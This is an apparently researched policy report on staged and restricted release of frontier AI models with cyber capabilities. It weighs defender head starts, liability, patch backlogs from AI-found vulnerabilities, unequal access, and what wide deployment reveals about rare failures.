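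### How likely are defenders to finish in time?

A selected defender gets an exclusive head start only by having protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year, and the window lasts τ years. The probability of finishing in time is then

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λS)τ</sup>)

The fraction is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if there is no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

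Commey uses μ = 2.5, which means deployment takes just under five months on average. The table gives the formula's results for several windows, including the 13 days that Google held back Gemini 4 Argon and the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

| Length of window | Attackers need about a year on average (λS = 0.95) | Attackers need four months on average (λS = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 0.08 | 0.08 |
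| Two months | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| One year | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Both columns are plausible for cyber capabilities. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected comparable capabilities to spread within six to eighteen months. If those are average waits, λS is between about 0.7 and 2. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on one exploit test after about four months, which would suggest a λS near 3.

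The table probably understates the benefit of Google's and Anthropic's windows. Neither window ended with an open-weight release, and the safeguards on the public versions preserved some of the vetted defenders' advantage.

Speeding up deployment can help more than extending the window. With λS = 3 and a three-month window, the chance of finishing in time is 0.34. Doubling the window to six months raises it to 0.43, but doubling μ instead raises it to 0.54. A developer that wants to protect hospitals might therefore do better by paying engineers to install patches than by delaying release another three months.

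A long window can also be nearly useless. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and no extension raises it above one in nine (about 11.1%). Commey also proves that if the head start is the only benefit of waiting, and waiting always has some downside, the best window shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster.

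### Which release policy comes out best?

Commey's full comparison adds the general benefits of access, opportunistic misuse, and the downsides of delay and of being unable to recall weights. At the starting values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights are close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access (−1.459) and minimally restricted weights (−1.955). The units are arbitrary, and the best window is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length isn't a recommendation.

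Protection by the selected defenders explains little of the delay's length. Their chance of finishing in time is 0.70 after one year and only 0.72 after 1.72 years. In the calculation, the remaining months are still worthwhile because they keep the model from attackers who don't yet have a substitute, and they postpone opportunistic misuse and the permanent harm from open weights.

Commey tested how much the starting values matter by varying thirteen of them at once and comparing the policies at 2,048 points across the chosen ranges. Widening the ranges changed the results considerably.

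| Policy | Share of points where it is best, main ranges | Share, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access was best at only 7.7% of points. Its share was more than four times as large with the wide ranges, even though the formulas were the same. These percentages depend on the numbers Commey chose to try, so they don't mean that open weights have a 44% chance of being the right policy.

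The comparison is more informative about which inputs matter. The share for controlled access falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' substitution to 12.9% in the fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse has a much larger effect, raising the share from 2.5% in its lowest quarter to 38.2% in its highest. The assumed benefits of openness also matter more than substitution speed, reducing the share from 31.5% to 6.5%. Two people could therefore agree about how quickly China will catch up and still disagree about release, because one expects much more opportunistic misuse.

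The choice also depends on who can use a released model first. At the starting values, immediate safeguarded release is better than the defender-first window only if defenders turn the weights into working protection sooner than sophisticated attackers turn them into attacks. Delangue and Papadatos disagree about whether a hospital can adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hosted most of their 2026 models for the public with safeguards, and none of the four policies closely matches that approach. Commey's controlled access includes hosting, but its starting values give it very little misuse and a defensive reach of 0.18, compared with 1.00 for open weights, so it resembles a trusted access programme. A public hosted model such as Fable 5 reaches many more people without releasing weights that can't be recalled. The good results for safeguarded open weights therefore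 aren't evidence that publishing weights is better than hosting a model for everyone.

### How does irreversibility count against open weights?

Commey represents the impossibility of recalling weights as a one-time penalty. The penalty covers expected losses from the persistence of copies, but not ordinary misuse, which Commey counts separately. Its starting value is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted ones and zero for controlled access.

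Multiplying the one-time loss by the discount rate gives its yearly equivalent, which for safeguarded weights is about 0.13 (0.38 × 0.35). If a hostile state already has a substitute, releasing the weights is better when the yearly gains in defence and other benefits, minus the added misuse, exceed 0.13.

Commey's starting values make this fairly easy. They give safeguarded open weights 0.26 more per year than controlled access for general benefits such as privacy, competition and local control. Over time that is worth about 0.74, almost twice the permanent losses, without counting any defensive use of the model. Halving these benefits or doubling the permanent losses would make the comparison very different. Commey acknowledges that controlled systems can also cause permanent losses, for instance if thieves break into the provider, and includes that possibility in the 2,048 points.

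A fixed cost also doesn't account for what the developer may learn by waiting, which is an important reason to avoid irreversible decisions. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage policy. A regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it.

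Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing harm of 30. Its expected value is 2, so releasing immediately looks worthwhile. Now suppose the developer can first run a trial that subtracts 1 from this value. If the trial reveals which case is true, the expected value rises to 7, because the developer can cancel a harmful release. If the trial reveals nothing, the expected value falls to 1.

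The case for delay therefore depends on what the developer can learn during it. A limited trial with vetted companies may show whether patches work, but it shows much less about what people will do with weights once they have removed the safeguards. Commey's laboratory can't learn during the delay, because it commits to a policy and a date at the start.

### What makes defenders use the time?

In Commey's formula, the deployment rate μ is fixed, but a company with a year to fix its software may start later than one with a month. Economists studied this problem for software flaws long before AI. Someone who finds a flaw can tell the vendor privately, but has to decide when to tell the public, which includes attackers.

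*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets the length of this protected period and a vendor that decides how quickly to patch. The best deadline falls between immediate disclosure and permanent secrecy, long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to push it to do so. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) notes that 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, became the industry norm.

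The same reasoning favours announcing a firm release date for an AI model, since an open-ended restriction puts no pressure on the selected defenders. But disclosing one flaw mainly threatens the vendor that failed to fix it and its customers, while releasing a model exposes everybody's software, including that of companies that never had early access and couldn't have prepared. A firm date may therefore push the selected companies to work faster, but if they don't, much of the damage would fall on others.

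Commey would tie release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a calendar date. Milestones prevent a release while defenders are unprepared, but they also let one slow partner delay the model for everyone else, so the plan would probably need a final deadline.

*Network Security*, an economics paper on software vendors, also considers the risk that a patch reveals the flaw before every customer has installed it. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* concludes that releasing an update can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. In that case they will probably find the flaw even without a patch, whereas it might stay hidden if searching were hard. AI makes searching easier for everyone, so keeping quiet about a flaw becomes less attractive.

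### Why might full liability be too much?

Another way to make defenders use the time is to hold them liable for the damage. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs whatever it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. An early-access window gives the bank time to remove flaws before an attack can begin, and the bank's liability determines how hard it works during that time.

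Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the damage can be better than making it pay for all of it. Full liability gives the bank more reason to prevent damage, but if an attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws soon, the attacker has a reason to hurry and exploit one first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the resulting reduction in damage.

Making a bank bear more of the damage from an attack can raise the total cost of repairs and damage, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a bank that bears half of the damage spends 4 on repairs and the expected damage is 20, for a total of 24. If the bank bears all of the damage, it spends 9 on repairs. Expected damage would fall to 12 and the total to 21 if the attacker carried on as before. But the attacker hurries, so expected damage falls only to 17 and the total rises to 26.

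The bank can't avoid this outcome simply by cutting its spending. If it went back to spending 4 while the attacker was still hurrying, damage might be 24 and the total 28. It would first have to convince the attacker that it planned fewer repairs, and the attacker would have little reason to believe this.

A window makes stronger liability more useful because the attacker can't begin until it ends. In Gans's main case, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But a long window also harms everyone who is waiting for the model. When that harm is large, a shorter window with partial liability can be better. Depending on the values assumed, the best combination can involve withholding the model, staging its release or releasing it immediately. If AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more cases, but the best window doesn't necessarily get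 longer.

Attackers may also react to repairs by giving up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), which studies attacks on AI systems themselves, models a defender who commits to a level of testing and repair before the attacker decides how hard to search. Testing and repair both affect what the attacker can expect to gain, and enough of both could make searching not worth the effort.

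The more likely reaction probably depends on the target. A gang that can choose among thousands of companies will tend to move on from one that repairs its flaws quickly, while a state targeting one particular bank has more reason to hurry. Gans's argument for partial liability is therefore strongest for organisations that attackers have singled out. His policy results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small enough, so they may not hold for a company with thousands of unpatched flaws.

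### Where does an estimate of 168 days come from?

Landolt and colleagues go further than Commey and Gans by calculating a window for an actual model, Mythos Preview. In their game, the developer decides how long to keep a new model from attackers, who have only the previous generation in the meantime. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait nine weeks for users to install it.

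The researchers estimated the chance that each step succeeds in a given week. An attacker with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance of finding the flaw and a 26% chance of building the exploit, so the two steps take about seven weeks on average. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, so the attacker usually finishes first. An attacker with only Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so a defender with Mythos Preview usually ships the patch first.

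Landolt and colleagues therefore find that defenders gain from having a better model than attackers, but gain very little when both sides have a better one. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Giving defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks (168 days) early brought it back down to 0.27. This head start was the best length for the developer after subtracting the cost of delay, and it is almost three times as long as the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

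The length of the best window is much less well supported than the reasoning behind it. It applies to a game with two software flaws, and halves if there is only one. The weekly chances came from the language model GPT-5.1, which played five experts estimating them from benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues also chose a cost of delay from the range in which some intermediate window is best. When they varied the experts' estimates at random, early access for defenders was still the better choice in 80% to 95% of cases, but random variation doesn't test whether the estimates were all wrong in the same direction.

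The most doubtful assumption is that attackers stay a generation behind for the whole window. If they need four months on average to find a substitute, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table, the chance that they still have none after 168 days is about 25%. At Commey's slower rate, that chance is about 65%.

### How far can we trust the assumptions?

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently. This fits theft or a leaked password, but not the release of an open model such as GLM-5.3, which reaches both groups on the same day. After such a release, the groups differ mainly in how quickly they can put the model to use. Defenders' repairs also help attackers, because published patches reveal flaws. Commey leaves this out, which makes the windows look better than they are.

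The assumption that attackers are equally likely to succeed on any day has the opposite effect. With λS = 3, it gives them a 22% chance of having a substitute within the first month, but a rival that has to train a new model is unlikely to be so quick. If the substitute instead arrived after exactly four months, a three-month window would give defenders a 46% chance of finishing in time, compared with 34% in the table. A four-month window would give them a 57% chance, so the 45% ceiling is partly due to the assumption.

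However, the formula allows some defenders to finish almost immediately. City AM's *Why Mythos could destroy Britain’s banking industry*, an opinion column, says a bank may need months to identify, approve, test and deploy a fix. For such a bank, an 8% chance of finishing within 13 days is much too high.

Commey's comparison assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or none. In 2026, companies outside Glasswing could still use public models. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the project, says these were considerably less powerful than Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. A weaker model might be enough to repair simple flaws but not to write a difficult exploit, in which case restriction would hinder defenders less than the formulas suggest. For other tasks, a weaker model could be enough for the attacker but not for the defender.

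Leaks are easier to add to this calculation. City AM reports that the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview on its launch day came in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. If each organisation has the hypothetical 0.5% chance per month of letting somebody in, leaks add about 3 to λS with 50 organisations and about 12 with 200. In a three-month window where λS is 0.95 before leaks are added, a defender's chance of finishing first falls from 42% to 31% with 50 organisations and 16% with 200.

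This exaggerates the damage by assuming that one leaked account gives every attacker lasting access. Still, adding partners lets more organisations repair their software but lowers each one's chance of doing so before somebody else gets the model.

The single deployment rate μ also combines two different jobs, finding flaws and patching them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats these as separate bottlenecks, while new flaws keep appearing. If attackers' activity grows faster than either one can handle, the expected number of exploits grows without limit. An AI model that finds thousands of flaws therefore does little for a company whose engineers can install only a few patches a week.

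Companies also keep writing new code with new flaws, which makes it harder to turn a head start into the "permanent advantage for defenders" that Anthropic hopes for. Patches for old code can last, but defenders would need to keep finding and fixing flaws in new code at least as fast as attackers exploit them.

Commey acknowledges inventing the starting values and lists six quantities researchers would need to measure. They include how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who depend on easy public access. AISI's lag of four to seven months doesn't measure the first, because it compares the release dates of similar models.

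## What did defenders gain from early access, and who was left out?

Early access to Mythos Preview exposed a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a free cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic reported in May that the model had built an exploit for forging certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake banking site that looked genuine. The flaw now has a patch, but the steps after finding a flaw take most of the time.

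A person first has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. Then they report it privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and publish a patch. Every manufacturer whose devices contain wolfSSL has to include the new version in an update, and the owners of those devices have to install it.

### Where the delay arises

Anthropic gives partners the model and also scans open-source software itself. Its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows how many flaws have reached each step. The table compares the 2 November figures with those Anthropic published on 22 May.

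| Step | By 22 May | By 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds a possible flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms check it | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| They confirm that it is real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reports a flaw to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers reply | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Maintainers publish a patch | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws straight to maintainers without confirmation from an outside firm, so some may be false alarms. The November figures also include findings from other Claude models.

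In April, over 99% of Mythos Preview's findings had no patch. According to the dashboard, 99.6% of possible flaws had no patch in May, and 98.3% still had none in November. These figures make maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the flaws. Maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws reported to them by May and 12% by November.

Some of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through this route because, it says, it lacked the capacity to report more. Once a flaw is reported, most of the delay is on the maintainers' side. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and maintainers published about 23 patches a week, so the number of reported flaws without a patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

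In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to timing. Its policy normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. It also thought its count left out some patches that maintainers had published without an announcement. But it acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

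By November, the 90 days had long passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, which is very unlikely, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Under Commey's assumption about how fast defenders work, about two-thirds should have been protected by then. False alarms and missed patches explain some of the shortfall, but overload probably explains more.

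Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws maintainers had already fixed, which would tend to be the easy ones.

The dashboard counts patches but not how many users install them. Anthropic warns that a published patch may not be widely installed, so even the 629 fixes may not have reached most users.

### Which results did maintainers confirm?

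Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the models. The table separates what the two companies reported from what the people responsible for the software confirmed.

| Flaws found | Who counted | Confirmation | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 serious flaws in Glasswing partners' software, by May | Partners and Anthropic | Partners know their own code, but few gave public figures | Anthropic gave no total |
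| 271 flaws in Firefox, with Mythos Preview | Mozilla, which makes Firefox | Yes | All 271 |
| 81 serious flaws in Firefox, with GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Mozilla rated them high severity | Many |
| 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, with GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Partial | 61 within 10 days, not all necessarily thanks to OpenAI |

The Firefox results are the most convincing, because Mozilla confirmed them and fixed many of the flaws. Anthropic reported that in earlier work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available model, found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mythos Preview found over ten times as many, though Mozilla may also have put more work into the later search.

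GPT-6 Cyber then found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, confirmed in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that these had survived checks with several generations of leading models. The earlier patches were still useful, but they evidently left serious flaws in place. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders need early access each time.

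The best evidence that a fix blocked working exploits comes from Pwn2Own, a contest that pays hackers for breaking into popular software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw two days before the contest in Berlin, and five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, probably because they had relied on that flaw. However, OpenAI's researchers had found the flaw with GPT-5.5, so the case is weak evidence for restricting the strongest models.

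Early access also had benefits beyond patching. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped staff at one Glasswing bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

OpenAI's agents picked out the security-relevant 7% of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and found 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them and wrote exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI then grouped the exploits by cause and counted 948 distinct flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw.

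Only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws and prepared patches for another 43, and people were publicly discussing a further 299. Some of those 61 patches would probably have appeared without OpenAI. The 360 flaws that others already knew about also show how quickly separate searches now find the same flaws, and some of the people searching may be attackers.

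OpenAI's researchers checked every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to maintainers. This was slow but necessary, because 20 of the 200 successful exploits the agents reported in an early run had used a different flaw from the one assigned. By the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings with proposed patches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

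On 8 November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". The remark appears in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. If he is right, Linux is doing much better than the average project on Anthropic's dashboard. It also has far more developers than most open-source projects.

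OpenAI has tried to supply some of the missing labour. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers from the security company Trail of Bits review the model's findings so that maintainers don't have to sort through them. By about July, OpenAI counted 858 findings in 41 open-source projects. It had produced 263 patches, and maintainers had accepted 143 of them. The 143 accepted patches equal about 17% of the findings, compared with 12% of Anthropic's reports by November, although the two companies count differently.

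### Are Anthropic's figures reliable?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had a patch, that something about the data looked "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic has since made some of the data easier to check by publishing a ledger of individual findings. For a flaw that is still secret, the ledger contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The ledger doesn't cover what partners found in their own private code, which is where most of the 10,000 serious flaws would be.

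Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the ledger with the dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard listed 421. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, so delay may explain some of the difference. The ledger also contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones.

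Garrity's comparison of severity ratings casts more doubt on the figure of 10,000 serious flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious. In May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had found a smaller gap in the same direction. They checked findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and confirmed 62.4% as that serious. If the partners also relied on the model's ratings, the 10,000 figure is probably much too high.

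The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a similar experience. Of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported, one was a real vulnerability, one was a harmless bug, and three were false alarms. Curl is a single project, and outside firms confirmed more than 90% of the findings they checked overall. But their test was easier to pass, because it counted a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers had no reason to fix it.

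### Who had no access?

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) note in their Lawfare article *Beyond Glasswing* that Anthropic's first partners were mostly large US companies. The June expansion reached more industries and over 15 countries, but most countries still had no partner. According to R Street, OpenAI's first group of vetted defenders for GPT-5.5-Cyber overlapped considerably with Anthropic's. A company rejected by one developer therefore couldn't count on getting access from the other.

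Ee and Kraprayoon worry most about "trailing-edge" organisations such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These often run old systems, can't compete with banks for security staff and have underinvested in security for years. They got by partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI attacks could quickly change that. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) named hospitals and water treatment plants among those at risk.

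A hospital without access to Mythos Preview can still benefit from it. If Microsoft uses the model to find and patch a flaw in Windows, every hospital that runs a supported version can install the patch. One vendor's patch can protect far more people than a hospital's own search for flaws, and Anthropic chose many of its partners for this reason. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security company Mandiant's finding that the four most exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. A few manufacturers make most of these devices, so giving them access could protect thousands of customers.

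But the hospital has to install the patch, and it has good reasons to test it first. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Vendors also can't fix software that the hospital wrote itself, equipment that nobody supports any more, or a badly configured server.

Organisations that install patches late are also at risk from attackers who study those patches. ITPro reports that the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled during 2026, according to Google's threat intelligence group, and that the number exploited followed a similar trend. The rise in exploitation is consistent with attackers learning from patches, but they may also have found more flaws themselves.

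### The security leaders' letter

In June, the US export-control directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders who already had them. Stamos's open letter asked the government to reverse the directive. Signatories included the security pioneers Katie Moussouris and Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. The letter had over 40 signatures on the first evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

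The letter argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Like Stamos, it said that other public models could write the short demonstrations of flaws that had worried officials. Security teams use these demonstrations to understand what they must fix. Stamos also feared a precedent that would discourage US companies from offering models for defensive research.

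These arguments are in some tension. If other models can do the same work, then neither attackers nor the defenders who needed only that work lost much when Fable 5 went offline. According to the letter, Fable's strict guardrails became a joke among security professionals on launch day. Mythos 5 was probably the bigger loss because it could build complete attacks. Companies that were using it to decide which flaws to fix first lost access for about two weeks, until the government exempted some of them.

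### Do most companies need the strongest model?

Other security experts think most companies can defend themselves without Mythos. In Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*, Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, says a company could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on its code instead and still find an alarming number of flaws. Aisle, an AI security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one.

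R Street cites another of Aisle's experiments, in which all eight open models tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. One model cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But Aisle, which has a product to sell, gave the models the relevant code, and recognising a flaw in a few pages is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

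Stronger models find more flaws in software that experts have already searched thoroughly. Given the same Linux system, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). By the end of OpenAI's analysis, maintainers had patched or prepared patches for 104 flaws, fewer than even the weaker model had exploited.

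The strongest model is therefore most useful to teams such as Mozilla's, which have already fixed the easier flaws and have engineers to fix the rest. A much cheaper model would give a typical company a longer list of flaws than it could handle.

Many attacks on smaller companies don't depend on software flaws. Axios cites Verizon figures showing that at least one in five incidents in the previous year hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those involved a software flaw. Finding more flaws would have done little about the rest, but better control over who can log in and what they can reach might have helped.

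### From managing access to promoting it

Ee and Kraprayoon accept that developers should sometimes restrict a model, but they compare the restriction to a Covid lockdown, which only gives people time to prepare. China suppressed the virus for about two years, then suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened with weaker vaccines and many unvaccinated elderly people. Defenders could waste their head start in the same way. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments and developers to promote access to defensive tools as well as manage who gets the models.

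They would first decide whom to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many sectors share. Next, developers and security companies would turn the models into tools that a hospital or water utility can use safely. They could test the tools on digital copies of the systems, since a mistake in a real water plant could hurt people. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is already spending more than $40 million on finding and patching flaws in hospital systems this way. Finally, publicly funded engineers would go to the organisations and install the tools.

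This fits the evidence from the dashboard much better than a plan that only gives out more accounts. If 4,458 reported flaws already lack a patch, another organisation with a model will mostly add to the list unless it also has people who can fix the flaws. Public money also makes sense because security vendors earn little from small utilities, while the public bears much of the damage when a utility fails.

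Time is the main difficulty. Ee and Kraprayoon say open models have trailed the best closed ones by about eight months, and more recent estimates of the gap in cyber abilities are shorter. A government can hardly set up a programme, hire engineers and test tools for water plants in that time. But the programme might be ready for later models, and engineers who install ordinary patches would be useful right away.

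### Would a broad release have fixed more?

The number of patches doesn't show whether restricting Mythos Preview helped, because nobody can observe what would have happened from April to June 2026 if it had been on general sale. A patch prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and exploited the flaw, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can count how often that would have happened.

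A broad release would probably have produced many more reports of flaws in open-source software but not many more patches, because the same overworked maintainers would have had to handle the reports. Many reports would also have been duplicates. Even under restricted access, Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Private code is different because a company can tell its own engineers to fix it. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security in May, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November from all of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic gave no severity ratings for these flaws, and many may have been minor. Still, if Mythos Preview had been released broadly, thousands of companies outside Glasswing could presumably have fixed more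 flaws, while attackers would have used it to look for flaws in the companies that hadn't fixed theirs.

Comparing Glasswing's first 50 partners with the 150 that joined in June might give a rough idea of how much early access helped. But the two groups came from different industries, serious breaches are rare, and companies often don't discover or disclose them for months.

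## What does wide use teach that limited testing misses?

A few hundred people testing a model before release can't think of everything that millions of users will try. Iterative deployment means releasing a series of models, watching how people use each one, and applying the lessons to the next. A wide release is therefore partly an experiment, and developers who delay it have to wait longer to learn from it.

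OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the best-known argument for this approach. If powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for it by treating weaker systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. An older OpenAI essay adds that people can then work out what they want from AI while relatively little is at stake.

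If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its surprises should be only slightly worse than the ones people have already dealt with. But improvements aren't always small, and Mythos Preview's was unusually large. Withholding a model can also make the next improvement larger for the public. Most of Anthropic's customers never used Mythos Preview, so in June they went straight from the Opus models to Fable 5.

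Medicine combines staged trials with monitoring after approval for a similar reason. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) notes that some side effects and unapproved uses of a drug are nearly impossible to anticipate, especially in groups the trials barely included. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same gap in AI, citing a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers among more than 300,000 real interactions.

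Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, says in IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow* that the best approach is to put everything out, rather than stage the release, so that everybody can discover the true problems and developers can fix them. This works only for problems that developers can still fix after people find them.

### How many uses does it take to see a rare failure?

Suppose a model fails seriously once in 100,000 uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n uses is

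1 − (1 − 1/100,000)<sup>n</sup>

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 300,000. (A quick way to get this number is to divide 3 by the failure rate.)

| Number of uses | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1 million | Over 99.9% |

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries would happen about 10,000 times a day at a billion daily queries, yet a test with 1,000 queries would miss it 99% of the time.

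A limited release can reach 300,000 uses if 20 organisations use the model 15,000 times each. But similar organisations use a model in similar ways, so their uses aren't independent. Suppose the failure occurs only in a kind of work that 2% of organisations do, and happens there once in 2,000 uses, so the overall rate is still one in 100,000. If the developer picks 20 organisations at random, the chance that at least one does this work is only 33% (1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>), compared with 98% for 200 organisations. With 20, the developer will therefore probably miss the failure, however many times they use the model.

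Real partners are even less varied, because developers don't pick them at random. The first users of the restricted models in 2026 were mostly security teams, technology companies and infrastructure operators. They can tell a developer a lot about finding software flaws, but hardly anything about how a lonely teenager will use the model. Since vetting is meant to keep attackers out, a trusted access programme also gives little evidence about how attackers would get past the public version's safeguards.

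Developers can partly make up for a small number of test queries by extrapolating from the results. Jones and colleagues put the same query to a model many times and measured how often it gave a harmful answer, since a query that is usually refused may still get one once in a thousand tries. They then used the ten queries with the highest rates in a small test to estimate the highest rate in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are imprecise, but much better than assuming that unseen failures can't happen. The method relies on test queries resembling real ones, so it doesn't make up for a lack of variety in the test.

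Past conversations can supply some of that variety. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's reply from a real conversation and having the new model write a new one. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. Before it saw the real rates for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur. Across several models, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, though a few were much further off.

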